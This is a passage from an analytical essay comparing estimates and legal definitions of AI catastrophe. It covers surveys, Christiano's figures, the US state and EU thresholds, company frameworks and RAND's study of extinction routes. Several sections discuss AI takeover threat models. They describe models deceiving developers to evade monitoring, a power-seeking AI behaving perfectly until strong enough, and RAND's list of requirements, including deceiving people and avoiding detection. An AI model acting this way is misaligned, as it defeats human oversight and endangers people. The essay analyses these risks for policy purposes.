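The mean is also about three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers to the first question ran from 0 to 70 per cent. When the researchers asked 241 AI models the same question, the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. The models learned from much of the same text, so their closer agreement is not a sign of greater accuracy.

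AI Impacts ran its fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the median answer to the general question doubled from 5 to 10 per cent. The mean rose only from 16.2 to 18.3 per cent. People tend to choose round numbers such as 1, 5 and 10, so the median can double when a modest share of them move up to the next round number. Answers also varied widely around the median. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of respondents answered 1 per cent or less and a quarter answered 25 per cent or more.

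Wording had an even larger effect elsewhere in the same survey. Respondents gave 2042 as the date by which machines had a 50 per cent chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They gave 2098 when asked when every occupation could be automated. An occupation is made up of tasks, so these dates should be close together. A question about the risk "within 100 years" therefore covers about 80 years of very capable AI for someone thinking about tasks, but fewer than 30 if they are thinking about occupations.

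AI Impacts received responses from about 10 per cent of the researchers it invited. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because these companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

### Framing and audience

Some critics object to the subject of the questions as well as their wording. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports the complaint that merely asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence. Open questions give a different impression. Portfolio mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. That result and the estimates of extinction risk can both be accurate, because a researcher can give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

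Who is asked can affect the estimate more than how the question is worded. In February 2026, 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety gave a median of 25 per cent for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, two and a half times the AI Impacts median for a similar event. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) adapted the general AI Impacts question for an audience at Harvard and found a mean of 50.5 per cent before the event began.

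People who attend an event on AI risk are unlikely to be typical. The organisers had also added the word "unimpeded" to the question, which may have led people to imagine AI development without any effort to slow or control it. The survey can't separate the effect of the word from that of the audience.

### "Drastically less" than it could have been

*Existential risk from AI survey results* reports a 2021 survey by Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answered by 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI. He asked for the probability that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been", without mentioning deaths or disempowerment. The median answer was 20 per cent for this happening because of too little technical research on AI safety, and 30 per cent for it happening because AI systems did not do what the people deploying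 them intended.

This wording is closer to the philosophical definitions of existential catastrophe than a death toll is, but there is no agreed threshold for "drastically". In the discussion that followed, Bensinger said that losing 10 per cent of humanity's potential would qualify. Another participant quoted Ord, who holds that very little of that potential remains after an existential catastrophe.

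Suppose someone sees a 15 per cent chance that AI will destroy 95 per cent of the future's value, and a further 20 per cent chance that it will destroy 30 per cent. That person should answer 35 per cent on Bensinger's reading and 15 per cent on Ord's. Bensinger had left the term vague because he thought most AI catastrophes would destroy nearly everything, so the exact threshold wouldn't matter. He later wrote that a number would have been useful. The respondents had also chosen to work on the problem, so their answers are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think.

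### One person's numbers

In 2023 Paul Christiano published separate estimates for several outcomes because people kept asking him for a single one. He defined "powerful AI" as AI that makes human labour obsolete. He counted an outcome as an AI takeover if AI systems that don't share human values govern the world, whether or not people die.

He put the probability of a takeover at 22 per cent. This consisted of 15 per cent for systems that humans build and 7 per cent for more advanced systems that AI builds later. He gave a 20 per cent chance that most people would die within ten years of powerful AI, 11 per cent because of a takeover and 9 per cent for other reasons, such as a more destructive war. He then added 15 per cent for other irreversible mistakes, such as a permanent dystopia. The total probability that humanity would ruin its future was

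22 + 9 + 15 = 46 per cent

This sum does not count deaths in a takeover separately because the 22 per cent already includes them. Each of the following headlines would fairly report his estimates.

| Headline | Probability |
|---|---|
| AI takeover will kill most people | 11% |
| AI systems built by humans will take over | 15% |
| Most people will die soon after powerful AI arrives | 20% |
| AI will take over | 22% |
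| AI will take over, or most people will die for another reason | 31% |
| Humanity will irreversibly ruin its future | 46% |

The 31 per cent is the sum of Christiano's figures for takeover and for deaths without a takeover. It is the closest equivalent to an answer to the AI Impacts question about extinction or disempowerment, but his own answer could have been lower because he thought a takeover might not be objectively terrible.

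The table omits "AI will kill everyone" because Christiano gave no estimate for it. If "most people" means more than half, up to 4 billion could survive. Christiano himself blurred the distinction between most people dying and everyone dying when he added up the total and called the 9 per cent an "additional extinction probability".

Published lists blur the distinction further. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts Christiano's 46 per cent next to other people's estimates of extinction, though it warns that definitions of doom vary. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists him at 50 per cent for human extinction from losing control of superintelligence, but his own closest estimate is 11 per cent, for a takeover that kills most people. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* also put a 50 per cent chance in its headline, after a podcast on which Christiano spoke of a "50/50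 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. On the same podcast, he put the chance of a takeover that leaves many or most people dead at only 10 to 20 per cent.

Christiano warned that his figures were rough guesses and that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 the next. That twofold variation is larger than the difference between 46 and 50 per cent, but smaller than the fourfold difference between 11 and 46, which comes from asking about different events.

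His estimates also assume that people will try to prevent a takeover. He later wrote that if nobody tried, the chance of a takeover by systems that humans build would be about 50 per cent instead of 15. In September 2026 he warned of an irreversible loss of control and, according to Semafor, saw "meaningful risk" of it "in the very near term". The 2023 estimates closest to that event are the ones for takeover, not the 46 per cent.

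## Thresholds in laws, government assessments and company rules

A law needs a threshold that a company can check and a court can apply, and the American states that regulate the most advanced AI have set theirs very low. In California, New York and Illinois, an incident can count as a catastrophe if it kills or seriously injures 51 people. Researchers usually set the threshold at a tenth of humanity, which is about 16 million times higher, and extinction is about 157 million times higher.

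### Three states, one definition

California enacted its law, SB 53, in September 2025. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, "catastrophic risk" is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use of one, will materially contribute to either of two losses. One is the death or serious injury of more than 50 people. The other is more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of property. The loss must arise from a single incident in which the model does at least one of the following:

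- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that people could find in much the same form without such a model, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. A fall in share prices does not count as a loss of property.

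New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which both take effect on 1 January 2027, have the same thresholds and exclusions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three definitions "virtually identical". New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities.

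An incident can qualify without any deaths if it causes 51 serious injuries. A cyberattack that hurts nobody but destroys $1.1 billion of data also qualifies, because damage to intangible property counts. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure in Shulman and Thornley's calculation, 51 deaths amount to $357 million, about a third of the financial threshold.

The definition also gives no figure for how probable a "material" risk must be. If a model had a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction, the expected death toll would be 800,000, but a developer could argue that the chance is too small to be material. The text does not specify whether a very severe outcome can make a low-probability risk material.

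### What follows when a model crosses the threshold

The laws mainly require companies to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments when they release a new model. Illinois requires the framework and an annual independent audit from 2028. None of the three laws forbids a company from releasing a model solely because it poses a catastrophic risk.

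New York's legislature originally went further, passing a bill in 2025 that barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amended version in March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). The amendment roughly halved the casualty threshold but removed the ban. An earlier draft of California's bill had also set the threshold at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. Legislators can more easily accept a low threshold that triggers a report than one that keeps a product off the market.

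All three laws have a lower threshold for reporting a "critical safety incident". If a company loses control of a frontier model and even one person is injured as a result, the company must tell the authorities, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two states. The company must also report a model that deceives it to get around monitoring, even if nobody is injured, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

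### Sixty deaths and none

In outcome F, AI causes a single incident that kills 60 people. Whether the states would call this a catastrophe depends on what the AI did. The incident qualifies if a frontier model gave expert help to someone who released nerve gas in a railway station. It probably doesn't if a model controlling a chemical plant misread a sensor and 60 workers died, because the model did not help with a weapon or escape anyone's control, and its mistake would not count as murder. If 60 people died in different towns after following the same bad medical advice, another obstacle would be that their deaths were separate incidents.

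Outcome D, in which people permanently lose control of their future but nobody dies, is harder to fit into the definition. The laws list evading human control, but only as a way of causing deaths, injuries or property losses. If AI systems stole $2 billion in one operation to pay for their takeover, the theft would cross the financial threshold. But if people gave up control one institution at a time because AI systems did the work better, there might be no theft and no single incident, in which case the permanent loss of control would not count as a catastrophe under any of the three laws.

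The reporting rule for deceptive models could reveal some takeovers early. But a company must report deception alone only if the behaviour raises catastrophic risk, which again means the risk of casualties or property losses. A company that expected a bloodless and orderly takeover could say it had nothing to report.

### Europe's unnumbered threshold

The European Union's AI Act applies a different test to general-purpose models, based on "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market because of the models' reach or their effects on health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale. In *Systemic Risk (AI Definition)*, heymhk explains that such harm grows through interconnected systems, so it is more than individual harm multiplied. The Act presumes that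 a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure.

This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or financial loss. *Recital 110* of the EU AI Act gives examples that include major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. A disinformation campaign that distorted an election could therefore qualify without physically hurting anyone. *Article 3* of the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which gives officials a better reason than the American wording does to take a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction seriously.

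A Code of Practice, which is a voluntary way to comply with the Act, fills in some of the detail, according to the chairs who drafted its safety chapter (artificialintelligenceact.eu). Companies that sign it must always assess four risks, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks, including threats to fundamental rights and societal well-being, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

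The Code treats loss of control as a risk in itself, so it covers a sudden version of outcome D even if nobody is hurt. It covers the gradual version less well, because each company assesses only its own model.

Without a numerical threshold, the provider largely decides what level of risk is acceptable. In the process CSET describes, the company estimates the likelihood and severity of each risk, judges whether the level is acceptable, and adds safeguards until it is. Two companies could assess identical models and reach opposite conclusions. *Safety and Security Framework (2025)*, a developer's plan that uses the same four categories, defines systemic risks as those that could foreseeably cause "large-scale harm", but doesn't specify how large.

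The European rules for events that have already happened are stricter than the American definition of catastrophe. The Act's definition of a serious incident includes a single death, so it would cover the 60 deaths in outcome F whether nerve gas or a faulty sensor caused them. Signatories must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

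### An American law that mentions extinction

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 defines "existential risk" as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction. It defines global catastrophic risk as the risk of events serious enough to significantly harm human civilisation, or set it back, on a global scale. Congress passed it as part of the annual defence bill.

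The Act required the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to assess and plan for such risks, but imposed no duties on AI companies. Officials needed the definitions only to decide what to study, so they did not need a numerical threshold. But a company that could be fined for failing to report "significant harm to human civilisation" would reasonably want to know how much harm counts as significant.

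The RAND Corporation carried out the assessment and published it in 2024 as *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*. It covered AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden and severe climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND focused mainly on how AI could make other dangers worse, for example by helping people develop a pathogen, but also included human disempowerment among the possible results.

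Congress adopted the extinction-only definition in the Act, so disempowerment is not existential, because people survive it. Outcome D, a peaceful and prosperous world under machine rule, could at most be a global catastrophe, and only if an official decided that the world had been harmed or set back. Outcome B, in which all humans die and conscious machines flourish, is existential, because the Act makes no exception for worthy successors.

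### What companies measure

AI companies set their own thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework covered "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. If "thousands" means at least 2,000, that is about 40 times the casualty threshold in the state laws. xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework was much closer to those laws, covering malicious uses that could cause more than 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage.

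These figures describe the harm that a company wants to prevent. The company has to act before anyone dies, so it tests for abilities that might lead to deaths. OpenAI distinguished a "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, from a "Critical" one, which could open new routes. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 used "critical capability levels" and referred to harm at a severe scale without giving a number. The levels included the abilities to manipulate people in high-stakes situations and to reason well enough to undermine human control.

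Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are also based on what a model can do. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic scientific training make and use known types of weapon that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it can significantly help more capable groups, such as a moderately well-funded team with expert support, produce weapons that could do far more damage than Covid-19 did. A model can cross either threshold even if no one uses such a weapon or intends to.

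A capability is only one part of the hazard in Benthall's formula. Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of making a working weapon from 1 to 5 per cent. If 10 people a year try and all of them use the model, the expected number of successes rises from 0.1 to 0.5. If 1,000 people try, it rises from 10 to 50. The model is equally capable in both cases, but the expected number of successes is 100 times higher in the second. Safeguards that stop most people from getting the model's help reduce the danger without changing its capability. A company can therefore truthfully announce that a model has crossed a threshold while the risk of mass death remains low, or that a model has not crossed it while the risk is rising because more people are trying.

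Companies can also change their own rules. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under its third AI safety level, after evaluators found that the model might help novices build biological weapons. In 2023 the company had promised to define the fourth level before its models reached the third. Anthropic replied that its policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete objected that the company had also promised detailed tests for early warning signs, and that these were missing.

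SB 53 makes such changes harder to hide and gives some company rules legal force. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. The company still writes the framework, however. It must describe how it sets thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't set those thresholds itself. A framework that addressed only harm to thousands of people would omit many smaller events that still meet the law's threshold of 51 casualties.

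### A warning to shareholders

The prospectus for Anthropic's planned public share sale also warns of catastrophe. Reuters saw a draft in September 2026 and observed that few companies, if any, had ever suggested that their product could lead to human extinction, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The version that Anthropic filed publicly with the Securities and Exchange Commission in late October kept the warning, saying that advanced AI systems without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

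A prospectus protects investors. The filing states that several of the dangers it describes could "adversely affect our business". It also warns that a serious incident involving another company's AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and lead to sweeping regulation. For this purpose, a catastrophe matters if it lowers the value of the shares. Human extinction would do that, as would a scandal that hurt nobody. Lost share value is the one loss that all three state laws expressly exclude from damage to property.

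Risk factors take up 93 of the filing's 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's prospectus. This is weak evidence of how dangerous Anthropic thinks its technology is, because companies have a legal incentive to list every danger they can think of: investors may sue over one they left out. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings, told CBS News that such long lists are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). David Hsu of the Wharton School still considered this "not an ordinary technology risk", because the company was asking investors to fund more autonomous AI while admitting that its capabilities might outpace its safety.

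The blogger thezvi made the opposite complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, arguing that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and downplays the danger. Both criticisms can be right. The sentence is extraordinary for a prospectus, but an investor trying to price the risk would learn little from it, because it includes neither a probability nor an explanation of what would make a risk existential.

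### The thresholds side by side

The table applies each threshold to the 60 deaths in outcome F and the bloodless loss of control in outcome D. Only the state laws require the harm to come from a single incident.

| Threshold | Deaths or injuries | Money | F | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois: catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries | More than $1 billion in property | Yes, if the AI acted in one of the listed ways | Only through property losses |
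| EU: systemic risk | No number | No number | Possibly, if the harm could spread | Yes under the Code, if the loss of control comes from a model it covers |
| US Act of 2022: global catastrophic risk | No number | No number | No | Possibly |
| US Act of 2022: existential risk | Human extinction | None | No | No |
| OpenAI, 2025: severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries | Hundreds of billions | No | Only through economic damage |
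| xAI, 2025: malicious use | More than 100 deaths | More than $1 billion | No | Only through damage from malicious use |
| Google DeepMind, 2025: critical capability levels | No number | No number | Depends on the capability involved | Possibly, since one level concerns human control |
| Anthropic: CB-1 and CB-2 | No number | No number | Only as evidence about a weapons capability | No |

### The case for low thresholds

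Lawmakers who want an enforceable rule have to set its threshold far below existential catastrophe, even if that is what worries them most. Nobody could observe a loss of 90 per cent of humanity's expected value, and after an extinction nobody would be left to bring a case. Hospitals and coroners can count 51 casualties, and a court can decide whether a model contributed to them.

Low thresholds also let governments act sooner. In Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*, Mary Edly-Allen, the Illinois senator who sponsored SB 315, said the law put safeguards in place "before a preventable catastrophe occurs". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* argues that governments can't track the dangers and respond unless developers disclose what their systems can do and how they assess catastrophic risk. A company that has to examine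 whether its model could help kill 51 people with a pathogen will also learn much of what it needs to know about whether the model could help kill millions.

This argument works best when small and large disasters have the same causes. It applies fairly well to pathogens, since the same help with laboratory work could lead to a small outbreak or a pandemic. It applies less well to takeovers, because an AI system with the goal of seizing power might have good reason to behave perfectly until it was strong enough to succeed. Years without a reportable incident would therefore be poor evidence of safety. The laws address this problem mainly through the rule on deceptive models, which helps only if the company catches the deception.

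SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't give larger dangers higher priority. Suppose a developer can fund only one of two safeguards. The first lowers the chance of a 60-death incident from 2 to 1 per cent, which prevents 0.6 expected deaths. The second lowers the chance of extinction from 0.02 to 0.01 per cent, which prevents 800,000 expected deaths. Both reduce a catastrophic risk under the law, and the developer could find the first easier to demonstrate to an auditor. The law allows companies to use several tiers of threshold, so a developer could set a separate one for extinction, but the law doesn't require this.

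### What they miss

Requiring a single incident excludes harm that builds up. If autonomous AI systems killed 40 people in each of 100 unconnected attacks, 4,000 people would die without any attack crossing the casualty threshold. Kasirzadeh's accumulative risk, in which many lesser harms weaken a society until it collapses, would fall outside the definition for most of its course. A legislature could instead add up the casualties from incidents with the same cause over a year. Without some time limit, almost any widely used product would eventually reach the threshold.

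Other harms cause no casualties. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophe instead of more immediate problems such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. The Act leaves other laws on those subjects in place, so its focus is reasonable where such laws exist, but no jurisdiction has an equivalent law for the permanent loss of self-government.

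The money threshold is harder to meet when the victims are poor. An attack that destroyed one data centre worth $1.1 billion would qualify, but one that destroyed everything owned by a million people with $900 of property each would not. The second attack would qualify only if it also killed or seriously injured more than 50 people. The casualty threshold is fairer in this respect because it counts the deaths of rich and poor people equally.

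The three state definitions also count foreigners, since none requires the victims to live in the state or even in the United States. 51 deaths in Lagos would count just as 51 in Los Angeles would. But the families in Lagos could not sue under these laws, because only the state's attorney general can enforce them. The exclusion of lawful federal activity also applies abroad, so if the US military lawfully used a frontier model in an operation that killed 200 people in another country, those deaths would not count.

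The European Act focuses more on harm within its own territory. Its first article, in AGORA's copy, provides for a high level of protection "against the harmful effects of AI systems in the Union", and its definition of systemic risk refers to the EU market. A provider could argue that this definition excludes a danger confined to people in Nigeria, but a model sold in Europe that could help start an epidemic in Lagos could probably also help start one in Paris.

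## Comparing AI with nuclear war and pandemics

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence calling for the world to prioritise reducing the risk of extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its signatories include Hinton and his fellow AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, as well as the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Krueger, a machine learning professor at the University of Montreal, later told a Canadian parliamentary committee that he had initiated the statement.

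### Three meanings of "alongside"

The sentence could mean that extinction from AI deserves as much effort as pandemics and nuclear war, that it would be as bad, or that it is as likely. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. Suppose AI has a 0.5 per cent chance of killing all 8 billion people, and nuclear war has a 4 per cent chance of killing 1 billion. Each risk then amounts to 40 million expected deaths, so a government that goes by expected deaths would give them equal priority, even though nuclear war is eight times as likely and would kill one-eighth as many people. The government would also need to know how much its spending would reduce each risk.

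Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, defended equal priority in the organisation's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), saying that the world had cooperated to reduce the risks of nuclear war and that future AI needed "the same level of effort". The headline put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", which sounds more like a claim about severity. Neither the statement nor the press release gives a probability. Hendrycks told Australia's ABC that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are" (Vincent, *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*). The phrase "on a par with pandemics and nuclear wars" comes from Roose's *New York Times* report, *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023).

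Hendrycks told Roose that he had kept the statement to 22 words so that experts who disagreed about specific risks and remedies could all sign it. Readers therefore can't tell from a signature which of the three claims a person accepts. Giving AI risk the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war also doesn't guarantee much action, since governments may be neglecting those too.

Taken literally, the statement compares the worst outcome of AI with the whole range of outcomes from pandemics and nuclear war. Extinction from AI would by definition kill everyone. A pandemic may kill 15 million people, as Covid-19 did in two years, and a nuclear war may destroy one city or hundreds. A fair comparison has to use the same outcome for all three.

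### What it would take to kill everyone

Most deaths in a large nuclear war would probably come from famine. Smoke from burning cities and industrial sites would rise into the upper atmosphere and reduce sunlight for years, causing crops to fail far from the fighting. In 2022 Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between Russia and the United States. Robock also signed the 2023 statement on AI risk.

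The larger war would meet Shulman and Thornley's threshold for a global catastrophe, but it could still leave about 3 billion people alive. The estimates depend on how much soot the fires would send into the upper atmosphere. In 2019, Reisner and colleagues predicted less soot and milder effects on the climate. For humanity to go extinct, something else would have to kill the people who survived the famine. The war would make that easier by leaving them less able to cope with another disaster.

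To cause human extinction, a natural pandemic would have to reach almost everyone and kill or sterilise almost everyone it reached. The 1918 influenza came nowhere near that. By one estimate, epidemics killed 90 per cent of the Indigenous people of the Americas after Europeans arrived. That was a catastrophe beyond anything in modern experience, but some people survived. Infectious disease contributed to fewer than 4 per cent of the known extinctions of other species since 1500.

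People might design a disease worse than any natural one. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie judged in 2017 that the chance of extinction from an engineered pathogen was extremely low, though they didn't rule it out. To cause extinction, such a pathogen would still have to reach communities that had cut themselves off.

A hostile AI system attempting a takeover might use nuclear weapons, a pathogen, or a method nobody has thought of. It could also remain active after the first disaster, which may explain why the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament thought an AI catastrophe was more likely than a nuclear one to end in extinction.

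| Hazard | What could kill most people | What would have to happen to the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Famine | A further disaster, or a lasting failure to feed themselves and have children |
| Natural pandemic | Infection | The disease reaches every isolated community and almost nobody is immune |
| Engineered pandemic | Infection | Someone deliberately reaches the communities that have isolated themselves |
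| AI takeover | Any of these, or another method | The AI pursues them or uses up what they need to live |

### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025 the RAND Corporation published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether AI could kill everyone if it tried. Vermeer (2025), in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, explains that he and two colleagues tried to disprove their hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely dispersed. They counted only the death of the whole species, not the collapse of civilisation, and examined how an AI might exploit nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate.

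The hypothesis held for nuclear weapons. The world has more than 12,000 warheads, but Vermeer argues that even if an AI launched them all, some people would probably live through the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

The researchers were less confident about pathogens, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of humanity would leave about 800,000 people, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The researchers thought engineered pathogens could probably kill almost everyone, but that an AI would then have to find and kill the people in isolated communities. They could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and would not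 rule it out.

Deliberate climate change came closest to disproving the hypothesis. The researchers concluded that an actor could in principle heat the Earth until no part of it was habitable. They called this "a true extinction threat", but found it unclear what AI would contribute. According to The Sociable, they also warned that a determined attacker might combine methods, and that survivors of one disaster would be more vulnerable to another.

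In all three scenarios, the researchers thought an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing human extinction
- control of important physical systems through the computers that run them
- the ability to survive and operate without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection.

The third requirement is a serious obstacle today, because data centres would stop when the people who supply their power and repair their machines died. The obstacle would be smaller in a world with many capable robots, so RAND's answer could change.

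The first requirement is more controversial. RAND concluded that extinction was implausible in its scenarios unless someone intended it. But Krueger fears that a small error in a superintelligent AI's goals could lead it to take the resources people need to survive, even if it had no wish to kill them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also describes a route to extinction that requires the AI to be competent but not to intend the result. People have driven many species extinct without meaning to, by taking their land. RAND argued that nobody could change the climate on the necessary scale by accident, because the work would have to be hidden from human observers, but an AI that already ruled the world would not need to hide it.

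The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on the subject, made a related objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025). It argued that an AI could take control first and kill everyone later, by any method and over any period. Taking control might require few deaths. In 1940 the Netherlands, then a country of 9 million people, surrendered after German bombing killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, roughly 0.01 per cent of the population.

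In the discussion of this reply, a commenter objected that it changed the question, because RAND had asked only about methods of killing everyone. The Observatory answered that control makes every method easier. This is convincing, since an AI with permanent control could keep human workers alive until robots could replace them. The Dutch example is weaker evidence, because German troops had already invaded the country and their occupation ended after five years. It shows that a conqueror can gain control without killing most people, but an AI would also have to keep control.

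*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* also criticized RAND for not explaining why an advanced AI would limit itself to three methods. RAND's failure to find a route to extinction is weak evidence that none exists. But the claim that something much cleverer than us would find one is hard to test, because no failed search could count against it. RAND's work is most useful for its list of obstacles, since researchers can check over time whether each one remains.

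### Track records and arguments

The atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945 showed what nuclear weapons do to cities. There have been near-accidents since. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided the report was a false alarm.

A track record also limits which estimates are reasonable. Washington and Moscow have both had nuclear weapons since 1949, and in 77 years they have not fought a nuclear war. If the risk had been 5 per cent a year, the chance of avoiding one for that long would have been only about 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, it would have been about 46 per cent. The record is therefore strong evidence against the higher figure but weak evidence against the lower one.

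Outbreaks provide even more evidence about pandemics, because they happen often and vary in size. There is less evidence about deliberate outbreaks. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to make a weapon from anthrax and attacked people with a nerve agent. Its history shows that some groups want to kill on a large scale, but that intent alone does not ensure they succeed.

Our ancestors' long survival is evidence that the risk of extinction from natural hazards is low. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall used it in 2019 to calculate that this risk is below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century. The calculation doesn't apply to nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or AI, which didn't exist for almost all of that time.

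No AI system has ever taken over a country, so the case for an AI catastrophe depends mostly on arguments about what more capable systems would do. Tests and early incidents provide some evidence about individual steps, such as the evaluators' warning about Claude Opus 4 and biological weapons. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites extensive evidence that adversaries can manipulate the most advanced systems. Such findings make misuse and accidents more credible, but they can't show how often these failures would lead to a permanent loss of control.

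Vermeer considers pandemics and nuclear war more "real, tangible concerns" than doom from AI. This is reasonable for disasters that kill millions, where the evidence includes actual deaths, but less convincing for extinction. Nobody has observed a nuclear winter or a pandemic designed to kill everyone, so estimates of those risks also depend on models and argument. His own study found no plausible way for nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

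### Ord's estimates and the dissent

The best-known comparison is from *The Precipice*, in which Ord estimated the probability that each source would cause an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years. The book was published in 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT.

| Source | Ord's estimate, 2020 |
|---|---|
| AI not aligned with human values | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
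| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| All sources, including others | 1 in 6 |

On Ord's figures, AI is 100 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Ord claimed only to have the right order of magnitude, and Thorstad has since argued that the estimate for engineered pandemics is too high. Ord's figure for AI also includes outcomes in which humanity is disempowered but nobody dies.

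A 2008 survey of researchers on global catastrophic risk gave a similar total, a 19 per cent chance of extinction before 2100. This supports Ord only weakly, because both results are subjective judgements from a small field and Bostrom, whose work shaped Ord's definition, helped to run the survey.

Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. They signed the 2023 statement, but Roose noted that LeCun had not. LeCun thinks doom from AI is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, whereas Ord ranks AI above nuclear war as an existential risk. The two rankings aren't directly comparable, because a nuclear holocaust need not be an existential catastrophe. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a large nuclear war this century, and 1 such war in 200 would permanently ruin humanity's future. The existential risk from nuclear war is then 1 in 1,000,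 which matches Ord's estimate, even though the war itself is twice as likely as the AI catastrophe he puts at 1 in 10. LeCun therefore disagrees with Ord mainly about AI, which he thinks is far less likely than that to cause doom.

### Which risk does an AI-made pandemic belong to?

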